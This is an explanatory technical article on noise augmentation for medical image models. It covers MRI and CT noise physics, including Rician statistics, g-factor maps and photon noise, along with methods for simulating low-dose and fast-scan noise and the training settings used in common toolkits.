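# Noise augmentation: training medical image models to tolerate low-quality and fast scans

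## Why do faster and cheaper scans cause trouble for medical image models?

Medical image models are programs that help doctors read X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Most learn from good scans, but hospitals then run them on scans that are noisier because of a shorter acquisition, a lower radiation dose or a cheaper machine. To prepare models for this, developers use noise augmentation, which means adding simulated noise (random speckle) to some of the training images and keeping the labels the same, so that the model learns to work on noisy input.

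### What the models do and how developers score them

A medical image model usually does one of three tasks. Classification assigns a whole image to a category, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Detection finds a lesion and marks its location. Segmentation outlines a particular organ or lesion by labeling every pixel, or every voxel (the three-dimensional pixel of a CT or MRI scan), as part of it or not.

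All of these models learn from labelled examples. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, trained a model to detect fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Three radiologists had labelled each radiograph as fractured or normal. During training, the network gives an image a score between 0 and 1, and an algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error slightly. The team started with a network already trained on an earlier set of wrist images, trained it further on 5,286 radiographs, and tested it on 640 others not used in training. Segmentation models learn the same way, but their labels are outlines. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, used 1,351 brain MRI cases with tumour outlines.

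During training, the network uses whatever image features help it match the labels, whether they reflect the medical content of the image or only its incidental appearance. These can include edges and textures that appear only in scans of the same quality as the training scans.

The usual yardstick for segmentation is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted outline and a reference outline:

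Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (predicted pixels + reference pixels)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap between the model's outline and the reference to 1 for identical outlines. If the two outlines each contain 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. The same error lowers the score much more for small objects. Shifting a square outline by one pixel lowers Dice from 1 to 0.99 if the square is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.8 if it is 5 pixels wide.

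For classifiers, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, also depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. If noise raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but accuracy at the old cut-off could fall sharply.

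### Scan time, dose and noise

An MRI scanner does not photograph the body. It records radio signals as raw frequency data, known as k-space, usually line by line, and a computer calculates the image from them. Random noise from the patient's body and from the receiving electronics comes along with the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the image signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Ayde, Vornehm and colleagues (2024), in *MRI at low field*, give the basic relation, which in simplified form is

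SNR ∝ voxel volume × √(acquisition time)

SNR grows with the square root of measurement time, so doubling the SNR by measuring for longer takes four times as long. Halving the width of a voxel in all three directions cuts its volume, and therefore its SNR, to an eighth. Recovering the lost SNR through measurement time alone would take a scan 64 times as long.

Most fast MRI saves time by skipping lines of k-space. The acceleration factor, R, is how many times fewer lines the scanner records than it would for a full scan. Several receiver coils, each of which picks up the body from a different position, supply the information that fills the gaps. This has its own price, the g-factor, an extra amplification of noise that varies from place to place in the image. Together they give

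SNR of the fast scan = SNR of the full scan / (g × √R)

With R = 4 and g = 1.2, the divisor is 2.4, which leaves about 42% of the original SNR. Even R = 2, the mildest common setting, lowers SNR by about 30% before any g-factor is applied, according to the German-language review *Accelerated musculoskeletal magnetic resonance imaging with deep learning-based image reconstruction*.

Real protocols make cuts of this size. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared 113 pairs of conventional and accelerated MRI sequences (single runs of the scanner) from 26 patients. The mean time per sequence fell from 110.8 to 53.7 seconds. The mean acceleration factor rose from 1.54 to 3.58, and the mean number of repeat measurements averaged together fell from 1.88 to 1.11. By the relations above, the raw data from the fast scans had roughly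 half to 70% of the conventional SNR, depending on whether one calculates from the scanner settings or the scan time. Deep-learning reconstruction, in which a neural network computes the image from the reduced data, then hid most of the degradation, and four neuroradiologists liked the fast images about as well as the slow ones.

Ayde and colleagues report that SNR also grows with the strength of the magnetic field, at least in proportion to it and under some conditions nearly with its square. Even if the growth is only proportional, a portable 0.064-tesla scanner would get about 1/47 of the SNR of a 3-tesla hospital scanner at identical settings, so portable machines have to use larger voxels and longer averaging to produce a usable picture.

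CT builds its image from X-rays that pass through the body, and the noise comes mostly from counting too few of them. According to *Quantifying robustness of CT-ventilation biomarkers to image noise*, radiation dose is proportional to the tube current multiplied by the exposure time, and noise is inversely proportional to the square root of that product. Cutting the current to a sixteenth therefore raises the noise fourfold. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts lung cancer screening at roughly 25% of the full dose of an ordinary chest CT, and a dose comparable to a chest X-ray at roughly 3%. By the same rule, noise doubles at the screening dose and rises almost sixfold at the X-ray dose. At the very lowest doses, the electronics also add noise, so the actual increase is somewhat larger.

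Faster and cheaper scans cause other problems besides noise. Larger voxels restore SNR but blend neighbouring tissues, so small lesions and fine edges fade. Skipping k-space lines can cause aliasing, which appears as ghost copies or streaks across the image. Contrast between tissues may weaken at very low field, and a portable scanner outside a shielded room picks up electrical interference. In CT, a lower dose can also shift the measured brightness. Li and colleagues used software to outline the lungs on simulated quarter-dose scans and flag emphysema from the share of very dark voxels. The outlines were good, but the emphysema results matched those from full-dose scans in only 58% of 50 scans. After the team corrected the average brightness offset, agreement rose to 92%.

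Motion is the one defect that faster scanning reduces, because the patient has less time to move. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, studied 775 Danish patients with suspected stroke. The MRI sequences that showed motion had lasted 210 seconds on average, against 175 for the rest. A commercial AI tool's accuracy at detecting bleeding was 88% on scans without motion and 67% on the 57 scans with it, a larger drop than for radiologists' reports, which went from nearly 100% to 93%. Only 12 patients had a bleed, so these figures mostly reflect false alarms and are a poor measure of missed bleeds. Still, a shorter scan with more noise and less motion could be a better input for such a tool than a longer, blurred one.

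### Why hospitals accept worse images

The most obvious reason to speed up scans is to examine more patients. An MRI examination takes between 15 minutes and an hour, according to the UK Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026). Acceleration software already runs on 54% of compatible scanners in the National Health Service, and services that use it carry out 14% more scans on average. The department expects up to 162,000 extra checks a year from a full roll-out. In *Expanding MRI access through AI innovation* (2026), the government of the Canadian province of Alberta promises 20% more MRI capacity, or over 41,000 more scans a year. Faster scans also help patients, because long scans are hard on children, people with claustrophobia and the critically ill, and some patients need sedation to lie still.

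CT doses are being lowered to limit patients' exposure to radiation. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* estimates that the 93 million CT examinations done in the United States in 2023 will cause about 103,000 future cancers. That figure comes from a risk model and is contested. McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, object that such papers, and the alarmed press coverage of them, lead people to see a valuable test as something to avoid. Doses are trending lower regardless of who is right about the total, because nobody wants to give more radiation than a diagnosis needs.

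A conventional MRI scanner costs about a million dollars per tesla, according to Ayde and colleagues. Ultra-low-field scanners, which work below 0.1 tesla, are cheap, need little power and can be wheeled to a bedside. *Diagnostic performance of ultra-low-field neurological magnetic resonance imaging* (Lockwood and Barrett, 2026) pooled 17 studies in which people read brain scans from these machines. Readers caught 90% of the abnormalities and correctly called 98% of normal scans normal, but they had trouble with lesions under 6 millimetres. The studies were small and differed a good deal, so the pooled figures are rough. Low-field scanners are already the norm in some countries, where a model that needs 3-tesla images is of little use. In Nigeria, they make up about 78% of installed MRI scanners, according to *Low-field and portable MRI technology*.

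### What happens to a model when image quality falls

A distribution shift occurs when a model is used on images that differ from those it was trained on. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes one common form, covariate shift, in which the images change but the relationship between image and correct answer stays the same. New scanners and protocols often cause it. Added noise fits that description up to a point. If a radiograph is grainy but the broken bone is still visible, the correct answer is still "fracture". If noise hides the break completely, the image no longer contains the answer, which is a worse problem for the model than an unfamiliar image.

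Lin and colleagues tested how well the scaphoid classifier tolerates noise and blur. They added Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, at six strengths to their 640 test radiographs, which have brightness values from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 92.0% on clean images to 77.3% at the strongest setting, a standard deviation of only 6 brightness levels. Always answering "normal" would have scored 54%. Strong blur did more harm than noise, reducing accuracy to 72.0%.

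Most of the added errors were false alarms, which rose from about 25 to about 110 among 345 normal wrists. Precision, the share of the model's fracture calls that were correct, fell from 92% to 70%. Recall, the share of real fractures that the model caught, fell only from 91% to 88%. The team kept the cut-off fixed, and a higher one might have prevented some false alarms while missing more fractures.

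Some models are less fragile. Shet and colleagues added noise of up to a fifth of the normal spread of brain intensities to 271 held-out brain cases, and the Dice score of their segmentation model hardly changed from 0.90. This may be because the noise was mild and because the model came from nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation toolkit whose default training already adds random noise to some images. The researchers did not train a version without that step, so its effect is unknown. Their results also suggest that some failures could go unnoticed. Under a severe bias field, a slow drift in brightness across the image, the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew by about a quarter, while its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%.

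The size of the structure also matters. When Li and colleagues lowered the simulated CT dose, the Dice score (here the agreement with the same software's full-dose outline) fell steadily for every organ they examined, but scores for the liver and lungs stayed high at doses where the score for a single vertebra did not.

Evidence from real scans points the same way, but the causes are harder to separate. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) reports an association between the quality of the test scans and the accuracy of the outlines of old stroke lesions. Poorer scans may also come from different hospitals with different patients, and an association cannot separate these effects. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate the causes for multiple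 sclerosis lesions, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. When a model moved to a new imaging centre, differences in acquisition were the largest factor, accounting for an average drop in Dice score of 6.5%. When the annotator changed, the largest factor was differences in how people draw outlines, at 7.4%. In both cases, the spread was larger than the average. Some of what looks like a scanner problem is therefore a disagreement about labels, which training with simulated noise will not fix.

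When noise is the cause, adding simulated noise in training looks like an easy remedy. A developer can quickly make a noisy copy of a clean scan without a new patient or a new label. Lin and colleagues note that earlier researchers had recommended this, but think it impractical to cover every possible kind of noise. The simulated noise also has to resemble what the scanner produces, and the finding has to remain visible underneath it.

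## What does scan noise look like, and how is it simulated?

In raw scan data, MRI noise is a Gaussian error in the recorded radio signal, and CT noise comes mainly from counting a limited number of X-ray photons. Reconstructing the image changes this noise. It can then have a different distribution and vary across the image, and neighbouring pixels can have similar errors. Developers who simulate noise have to decide how many of these effects to reproduce.

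### From Gaussian to Rician noise in MRI

An MRI receiver records the real and imaginary parts of the signal at every point of k-space. Thermal noise adds an independent Gaussian error to each part, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. An inverse Fourier transform then converts the data into an image. Each pixel is a weighted sum of the data, and a sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the real and imaginary parts of each pixel have Gaussian noise too, with standard deviation σ.

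Radiologists, and most models, do not see the two channels. They see the magnitude, which combines them into one brightness value. Suppose the noise-free signal in a pixel is A, and the whole of it lies in the real channel. With noise n1 in the real channel and n2 in the imaginary one, the magnitude is

M = √((A + n1)² + n2²)

If A = 100 and σ = 20, the noise might be n1 = 10 and n2 = −30. The pixel's brightness is then √(110² + 30²), about 114. In an empty pixel, where A = 0, the same noise gives √(10² + 30²), about 32. Squaring removes the minus signs, so noise in an empty region can only add brightness.

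To get the full distribution of M, picture the two channels as the axes of a plane. The noisy values form a round cloud centred on the point (A, 0), and M is the distance from the origin. The probability of a given M is therefore the density of the cloud added up around a circle of radius M. At an angle θ on that circle, the density is proportional to exp(−(M² + A² − 2AM cos θ) / 2σ²). Adding it up over all angles gives

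p(M) = (M/σ²) × exp(−(M² + A²) / 2σ²) × I0(AM/σ²)

where I0 is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero, that stands for the sum over the angles. This is the Rician distribution, and the usual reference for its role in MRI is Gudbjartsson and Patz's *The Rician distribution of noisy MRI data* (1995).

In the empty background A is zero, I0 equals 1, and the formula shrinks to (M/σ²) × exp(−M²/2σ²), the Rayleigh distribution. When A is much larger than σ, the imaginary noise hardly matters. It adds only about n2²/2A to the brightness, M is close to A + n1, and the noise looks Gaussian again. The small remainder averages σ²/2A, which is the bias at high SNR. At lower SNR the exact mean comes from a longer formula, which Karat, Jallais and colleagues (2026) give in *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation*. It yields these values:

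| True signal | Mean magnitude | Excess over the true signal | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25σ | 1.25σ | 0.66σ |
| 1σ | 1.55σ | 0.55σ | 0.78σ |
| 2σ | 2.27σ | 0.27σ | 0.91σ |
| 5σ | 5.10σ | 0.10σ | 0.99σ |

The bias is 2% of the signal at an SNR of 5 and 14% at an SNR of 2. It also reduces contrast between dark tissues. Two tissues with true signals of 0 and 2σ differ in average brightness by only about 1σ in the magnitude image. The standard deviation in the empty background is a third smaller than σ, so measuring noise there requires a correction.

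Averaging does not remove the bias. If a hospital averages many magnitude images of a tissue with a true signal of 2σ, the result settles at 2.27σ. Denoising has the same limit. Karat and colleagues simulated 500 noisy measurements at low SNR and applied a common denoising method, which reduced the spread but left the average at the Rician mean. They were working on diffusion MRI, in which a model estimates tissue properties from a series of weak signals. Models trained on simulated signals without the magnitude bias made systematic errors, which grew as SNR fell. To correct this, the team shifted each simulated signal to its Rician mean, then added Gaussian noise at the level that remained in the real data after denoising. The right noise for a simulation therefore depends on how the model's input images have already been processed.

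Adding Gaussian noise directly to a magnitude image does not reproduce the bias. Dark regions keep their correct average, and about half of the empty pixels turn negative. Setting those pixels to zero raises the background average to only 0.40σ, compared with 1.25σ for Rician noise. Simulating Rician noise takes little more effort, since it only requires drawing two noise images, adding one to the original image, and combining the result with the other using the formula for M. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) does this with σ between 0.07 and 0.15 of the image's brightness range. At the strongest setting, an area that should be black has an average brightness of about 0.19.

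### Coils, g-factor maps and filters

The Rician formula with one fixed σ describes a scanner with a single coil that records all of k-space. Modern scanners have many coils and usually skip part of k-space. In *A review on statistical noise models for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Aja-Fernández, Vegas-Sánchez-Ferrero and Tristán-Vega explain how this affects the noise.

The g-factor measures the extra noise in an accelerated scan compared with a full scan using the same coils, after allowing for the factor √R. A scan with R = 2 skips every other line of k-space, which folds the image so that two distant points land on the same pixel. The scanner separates them by comparing coils, because each coil picks up the two points with different strengths. If coil 1 picks up point a at strength 1 and point b at strength 0.5, and coil 2 does the reverse, the coils record a + 0.5b and 0.5a + b. The scanner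 finds a by subtracting half of the second reading from the first and dividing by 0.75. The noise in a is about 1.5 times the noise in one coil, and the g-factor is 1.7. If the strengths are 1 and 0.9 instead, the two readings are nearly the same and the scanner divides by 0.19. The noise in a is then 7.1 times the noise in one coil, and the g-factor is 9.5.

Coils differ least in the signal they receive from deep inside the body, so noise is often strongest there. A g-factor map records the g-factor at every pixel. *SNRAware* (Xue, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a g-factor as high as 2.52 in the centre of a water-filled test object scanned at R = 4. In ten heart scans at R = 5, the g-factor averaged about 4 in the blood and heart muscle. By the SNR formula for fast scans, skipping lines cut the SNR there by a factor of about 2.2 and the coil geometry cut it by a further factor of 4,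 leaving about a ninth of the SNR of a full scan.

The noise distribution also depends on how the scanner combines the signals from its coils. SENSE, one of the two dominant methods, solves equations like those above to produce a single complex image. The magnitude of that image is Rician at each pixel, with a σ that varies across the image. GRAPPA, the other method, fills in the missing k-space lines for each coil separately. The scanner may then combine the coil images by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This sum includes two squared noise terms per coil, so the noise floor rises with the number of coils, from about 1.25σ for one coil to about 3.9σ for eight independent coils. Real coils share some noise, so they behave like a smaller number of noisier coils. Aja-Fernández and colleagues recommend approximating the distribution in these images with the noncentral chi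 distribution, a generalisation of the Rician.

Scanners also filter their data, which correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. Adjacent results then share one of their two original pixels, so their noise has a correlation of 0.5. The noise is weaker by a factor of 0.71 but coarser, because a random bright spot now covers two pixels. Real filters work on k-space, where fine detail sits at the edges. Fading out the edges removes the finest grain and leaves blotches. Padding k-space with zeros to produce a larger image has a similar effect, because the extra pixels are interpolated from measured ones. Blotches are a harder test than fine grain for a model that looks for small lesions, because they are closer to lesions in size and shape.

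### A worked recipe: SNRAware

Xue and colleagues built a noise simulator that includes all these effects. They used it to train denoising networks, which need pairs of noisy and clean images. The clean images were 2.9 million frames from 96,605 short films of the beating heart, recorded at 3 tesla with R = 2. The team kept the complex images, with both channels, and scaled them so that the noise already present had a standard deviation of exactly 1. The simulator then makes a noisy copy of an image in four steps:

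1. It draws white noise, meaning noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, for both channels. The strength σ is a random value between 0 and 32, so the new noise can be up to 32 times as strong as the noise in the original.
2. It multiplies the noise by a g-factor map picked at random. Xue and colleagues calculated maps for every acceleration factor from 2 to 8, even though they had scanned only at R = 2. The scanner's calibration data show how each coil receives signal from each place, and that is enough to work out how a faster scan would amplify noise.
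3. It filters the noise in k-space with a Gaussian filter of random width. Half of the time it also applies a partial-Fourier filter, which imitates scans that record only part of k-space in one direction, in some cases as little as 55%. It may also blank out the highest frequencies, as in a scan of lower resolution. It chooses the settings separately for the two directions of the image.
4. It adds the noise to the clean image and divides the sum by √(σ² + 1).

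The 1 in the last step stands for the noise in the original image. Independent noises add by their squares, so original noise of size 1 and added noise of size σ make a total of √(σ² + 1). Dividing by this total brings the noise back to 1 and scales down the signal from the anatomy by the same factor. In the team's example, a region with an SNR of 95 drops, at σ = 32, to about 3 where the g-factor is 1 and about 1.5 where it is 2, ignoring the effect of the filters.

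Because the noise is added while the image is still complex, computing the magnitude later produces the Rician bias automatically. A developer could also train a segmentation model on the same noisy copies, keeping the original outlines as labels, although Xue and colleagues did not try this. They trained other denoisers with simpler noise, using either white noise or magnitude images without information about the reconstruction, and these performed clearly worse on test images with the full noise.

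The recipe needs the raw data and a short noise-only measurement. Siemens scanners make this measurement automatically, but some public datasets, such as fastMRI, do not include it. All the data came from one manufacturer's scanners at one site. If a scanner applies another processing step that alters the noise, a developer has to add that step to the simulator.

### Photon noise and streaks in CT

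If I0 photons enter the body along one ray of a CT scan and the total attenuation on the way is p, the expected count at the detector is I0 × e^(−p). The computer calculates p as −ln(N / I0), where N is the measured count.

Photon counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a ray with an expected count of N has a relative error of 1/√N. With 100,000 photons entering, a ray with p = 4, roughly 20 centimetres of water, delivers about 1,830 photons with an error of 2.3%. A ray with p = 8 delivers about 34 photons with an error of 17%. At a tenth of the dose, the second ray delivers 3.4 photons on average. About 3.5% of these readings are zero, and because zero has no logarithm, the software has to substitute another value. The detector's electronics also add a roughly constant Gaussian error, which is negligible at 1,830 photons but not at three.

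The standard method builds the image by sharpening each set of readings and smearing every reading back across the picture along its ray, so an error in one reading becomes a faint line. In a round cross-section, rays from all directions have errors of similar size, and the lines blend into fine grain. At the shoulders, rays that run from side to side cross far more tissue than those that run from front to back, so their errors are larger and appear as sideways streaks.

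Kristof, Eulig and Kachelrieß (2025), in *Noise‐augmented deep denoising*, tested how much these streaks matter to a network. They simulated scans at a tenth of the dose from 39 patients' CT scans. For each noisy image, they also generated up to ten images of pure noise by drawing new photon errors for the same patient and reconstructing them. The network received these extra images as input both in training and in use, so "noise-augmented" here doesn't mean trained on noisier copies. The extra images show where streaks tend to form in that patient, but not the particular streaks in the image being denoised.

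Ordinary denoisers often left streaks that looked like anatomy, and the versions given extra noise images removed them more reliably. For the simplest network, ten noise images raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the standard-dose image) from 41.6 to 43.1 decibels. Enlarging the network to the same number of adjustable weights raised it only to 41.8. The visible improvement was greatest in cross-sections such as the shoulders. The test set had only four patients and all the noise was simulated, but the comparison is still good evidence that streak patterns carry information a network cannot easily work out from a small patch of the image, because they depend on the shape of the whole body. Independent noise in each pixel has no such patterns, so training with it cannot prepare a model for them.

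### Adding CT noise to raw data or to the finished image

The most faithful simulation adds noise to the scanner's own readings and then reconstructs the image. Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, describe a validated method of this kind, published by Yu and colleagues in 2012. To imitate a fraction a of the original dose, it adds Gaussian noise to each reading p with the variance

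(1 − a)/a × e^p/N0 × (1 + (1 + a)/a × Ne × e^p/N0)

where N0 is the number of photons that entered along the ray and Ne represents the electronic noise. The term e^p/N0 is one divided by the photon count, so it is the variance the reading already has. The first factor says how much to add: at a quarter of the dose, three times the existing variance, for a total of four times. The last bracket adds the electronic noise, which grows in importance as the count falls. The method also allows for the scanner's adjustments of the beam across the body. The obstacle is access, since few developers have the raw readings and the scanner's calibration.

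A common way to simulate scan noise without raw data is to work backwards from the finished image. The developer calculates the readings a scanner would have obtained from it, adds photon and electronic noise, and reconstructs a new image, which has realistic streaks. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) simulates a scan at 5% of the dose this way and checks whether noise in three uniform regions rose as theory predicts for that dose. But the finished image has already lost detail to the scanner's filters, and the calculation treats its existing noise as part of the patient. Kristof and colleagues also used this method, but left out electronic noise and the shaping of the beam.

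Other developers add noise directly to the finished image. This is difficult because the logarithm, interpolation and filtering leave noise with no known exact formula, according to *Noise-Inspired Diffusion Model for Generalizable Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025). Li and colleagues did not need a formula to simulate the low-dose chest scans described earlier. They subtracted each full-dose image from a matching image at 10% dose, which left an image of the noise alone, and then added this noise to the full-dose image at different strengths. For a target dose D, written as a fraction, the multiplier is √((1/D − 1)/9), or 0.58 at a quarter of the dose and 1.9 at 3%. The result keeps the streaks and grain of the original noise, but it probably contains too little electronic noise at the very lowest doses. Each patient also has only one noise image, so a network trained on many copies of a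 scan would get the same noise pattern every time.

Simulated noise can look realistic without matching the noise in real low-dose scans. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of making standard chest scans resemble low-dose ones. Working backwards from the finished image gave fine grain. A neural network that had learned to copy the raw-data method gave coarser noise, with streaks near the chest wall. A CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one collection of images into the style of another without matched pairs, gave slightly blurred images. The team then measured the distance between the statistics of each set and those of real low-dose scans, where lower is better. Untouched standard-dose scans scored 1.15 and the CycleGAN images 0.17. The first two methods scored 4.07 and 4.67, so by this measure they moved the images further from real low-dose scans. The CycleGAN had an advantage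 because the team had used the same measure to choose its final version. The measure was also a poor predictor of how useful the images were for training, as nodule classifiers trained on any of the three sets did better on real low-dose scans than one trained on standard-dose images.

### What the shortcuts get wrong

A common mistake is to forget that the starting image is already noisy. Suppose a tissue has a signal of 100 and an SNR of 12, and the target SNR is 10. The existing noise is 8.3 and the target noise is 10, so the noise to add is √(10² − 8.3²), or about 5.5. A developer who adds 10 gets a total of 13 and an SNR of 7.7. The error shrinks as the original gets cleaner relative to the target. In CT, adding the full photon noise of a half-dose scan to an image that already has its own makes the result about 22% too noisy, compared with about 5% for a tenth-dose scan.

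Most archives store only magnitude images, which lack phase, the split of the signal between the real and imaginary channels. The missing phase doesn't matter when noise is independent from pixel to pixel, because such noise has the same distribution in every direction of the complex plane. Adding Rician noise to a magnitude image then gives exactly the right distribution, even if the image is already noisy. This method fails when neighbouring pixels share noise, because the actual phase varies across the body and changes how the shared noise combines with the signal. It also fails for simulated partial-Fourier scans. An image without phase has a symmetrical k-space, in which one half duplicates the other, so a simulation that discards part of it loses less information than a real scan would.

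The third error is simulating uniform noise. In the water-filled object above, the g-factor at R = 4 was 2.52 in the centre and close to 1 where it was lowest. Applying a g-factor of 1.75 to the whole image would give the centre about 30% too little noise and the least noisy areas 75% too much. A model could then look robust on average but still fail on deep structures, where real fast scans are noisiest.

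When the exact noise is unknown, a developer can train on a range of noise levels. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) describes an MRI reconstruction network trained on data simulated from non-medical pictures. The simulated noise spans a wide range of SNRs to allow for different field strengths and protocols, but the pattern of skipped k-space lines matches the real scans exactly. This makes sense because the pattern is a known scanner setting, while the noise level changes from patient to patient.

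## How is noise added during training, and why should it help?

Noise augmentation adds a few steps to an ordinary training run. Each time the network needs an example, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a training image x and its label y.
2. With probability p it decides to degrade the image. Otherwise it goes straight to step 5.
3. It draws a noise level σ at random from a range that the developer has chosen.
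4. It generates new random noise of that strength and adds it to the image, using a simulation such as those in the previous section.
5. It normalises the image, which usually means subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation.
6. It compares the network's prediction with the original label y and adjusts the weights.

The segmentation toolkit nnU-Net trains for 1,000 rounds of 250 steps, with at least two image patches per step, according to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019). That makes at least 500,000 patches, and at the toolkit's default p of 0.15, about 75,000 of them get noise.

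### Choosing the settings

The probability p sets the mix of clean and noisy training examples. If p is 1, the network never trains on clean scans and may get worse at handling them. In *Noise2Recon*, Desai, Willis and colleagues (2021) tried four values of p with a network that reconstructs knee MRI from undersampled k-space. They scored its reconstructions of clean scans by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well fine structure matches a reference image and equals 1 for a perfect match. The scores were 0.875 at p = 0.1, 0.889 at 0.2, 0.894 at 0.3 and 0.861 at 0.5. Adding noise to up to about a third of the training examples therefore did not harm performance on clean scans. The test set had only three patients, and the comparison left out noisy scans, so it does not show which p is best for noisy scans.

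The range of σ should extend to the noise level of the noisiest scans the model will be used on. In the same experiments, networks trained on a narrow band of noise levels did poorly on scans noisier than that band. How σ is drawn also matters. nnU-Net draws the variance σ² uniformly between 0 and 0.1, which puts half of the noisy patches above σ = 0.22. Drawing σ itself uniformly up to the same maximum would put half above 0.16.

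Step 4 generates new noise every time so that only the anatomy repeats between rounds. If the developer stored one noisy copy of each scan, the speckle would repeat too, and the network could memorise it and use it to recall the scan's label.

Noise should normally be added before normalisation, because real scans already contain noise when they are normalised. If a scan's brightness has a standard deviation of 1 and the added noise does too, the noisy scan has a standard deviation of √2, and normalising it shrinks the contrast between tissues by 29%. Normalising first and adding noise afterwards therefore trains the network on contrast that is too strong. nnU-Net uses this reverse order, but its strongest noise raises the standard deviation only from 1 to 1.05, so the error is small. The order matters even less for CT, because nnU-Net rescales all CT scans in a dataset by the same fixed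 numbers.

With Rician noise, the order of normalisation and adding noise is critical. Many values are negative after normalisation, and the Rician formula squares them, so a dark voxel at −1 comes out as bright as one at +1, even if the noise level is zero.

Developers can add noise during training with common ready-made tools such as MONAI, TorchIO's *RandomNoise* and Albumentations' *RicianNoise*, but their defaults are quite different. TorchIO's development version includes *Noise*, which offers Rician noise as an option.

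| Tool | Default noise | Default p | Default σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | Gaussian | 0.15 | 0 to 0.32, after normalisation |
| TorchIO's *RandomNoise* | Gaussian | no value specific to noise | 0 to 0.25, in the image's own units |
| TorchIO's *Noise* | Gaussian | no value specific to noise | always 0.25, in the image's own units |
| MONAI (Gaussian function, older version) | Gaussian | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1, in the image's own units |
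| Albumentations | Rician | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.15 of the full brightness scale |

σ is easy to set wrongly because its effect depends on the image's brightness scale. In TorchIO, a σ of 0.25 is invisible on a raw MRI scan with brightness values in the hundreds but overwhelms an image scaled from 0 to 1. MONAI's Rician noise function has an option that avoids this by setting σ relative to the spread of the image's brightness values. In Albumentations, the default σ is 13 to 38 brightness levels for an 8-bit image. The scaphoid classifier from the first section lost 15 points of accuracy at a σ of 6, so this default would miss the mild noise that already harmed that classifier.

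nnU-Net's default range of training noise extends beyond the noise in Shet and colleagues' brain tumour test, which stopped at a fifth of the normal brightness spread. If they kept that default, training had already covered every noise level in the test.

### Training on the conditions of use

The simplest argument for noise augmentation is that a network does best on the kind of image it trained on. The steps above minimise a weighted average,

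total loss = (1 − p) × loss on clean images + p × loss on noisy images

If a network relies on fine texture that is visible only in good scans, it does well on the clean training images and badly on the noisy ones. Training then pushes it to rely more on features that survive the noise, such as the overall shape of a lesion. A large enough network may also learn to estimate how noisy an image is, and rely on fine texture only when the image is clean.

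This argument assumes that the simulated noise resembles real noise. Fabian, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Data augmentation for deep learning based accelerated MRI reconstruction with limited data*, go further and argue that augmentation should preserve the noise statistics. Their method, MRAugment, flips, shifts, rotates and stretches MRI images in ways that keep the noise Gaussian, because networks perform poorly when training noise differs greatly from test noise. But they assume that training and test scans come from the same scanner and protocol. That assumption fails when a hospital moves to faster scans, and the same reasoning then supports adding noise.

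### Why noise smooths the model

Noise also discourages a network from reacting sharply to tiny changes in the image. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives this result for small noise.

Take an image with a single pixel x. The network's output is f, the label is y, and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². A Taylor expansion approximates the output on the noisy image from the slope f′ and the curvature f″ at the clean one:

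f(x + ε) ≈ f + εf′ + ½ε²f″

Subtracting y and squaring gives the squared error. Without the terms in ε³ and higher, it is

(f − y)² + 2ε(f − y)f′ + ε²f′² + ε²(f − y)f″

Now average over many draws of the noise. The average of ε is zero, so the second term disappears. The average of ε² is σ². In an image with many pixels, independent noise also makes the products of different pixels' errors average to zero. The slopes and curvatures simply add up over the pixels, which gives

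average loss ≈ (f − y)² + σ²|∇f|² + σ²(f − y)∇²f

Here |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes, one for each pixel, and ∇²f is the sum of the curvatures. (Bishop prints the curvature term at half this size, which does not affect the conclusion.)

The curvature term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the output with the lowest squared error is the average label of all images like x. Around that output, f − y is positive for some cases and negative for others, and averages close to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus σ²|∇f|², which penalises steep responses and is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

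Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels of equal brightness. One model estimates the brightness from a single pixel, and another averages all 100. On a clean image they give the same answer. The single-pixel model has a slope of 1 for one pixel, so |∇f|² is 1. The averaging model has a slope of 0.01 for each of 100 pixels, so |∇f|² is 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01. At σ = 0.3, noise adds 0.09 to the first model's loss and 0.0009 to the second's. Training with noise therefore favours averaging, which is also more accurate on noisy scans.

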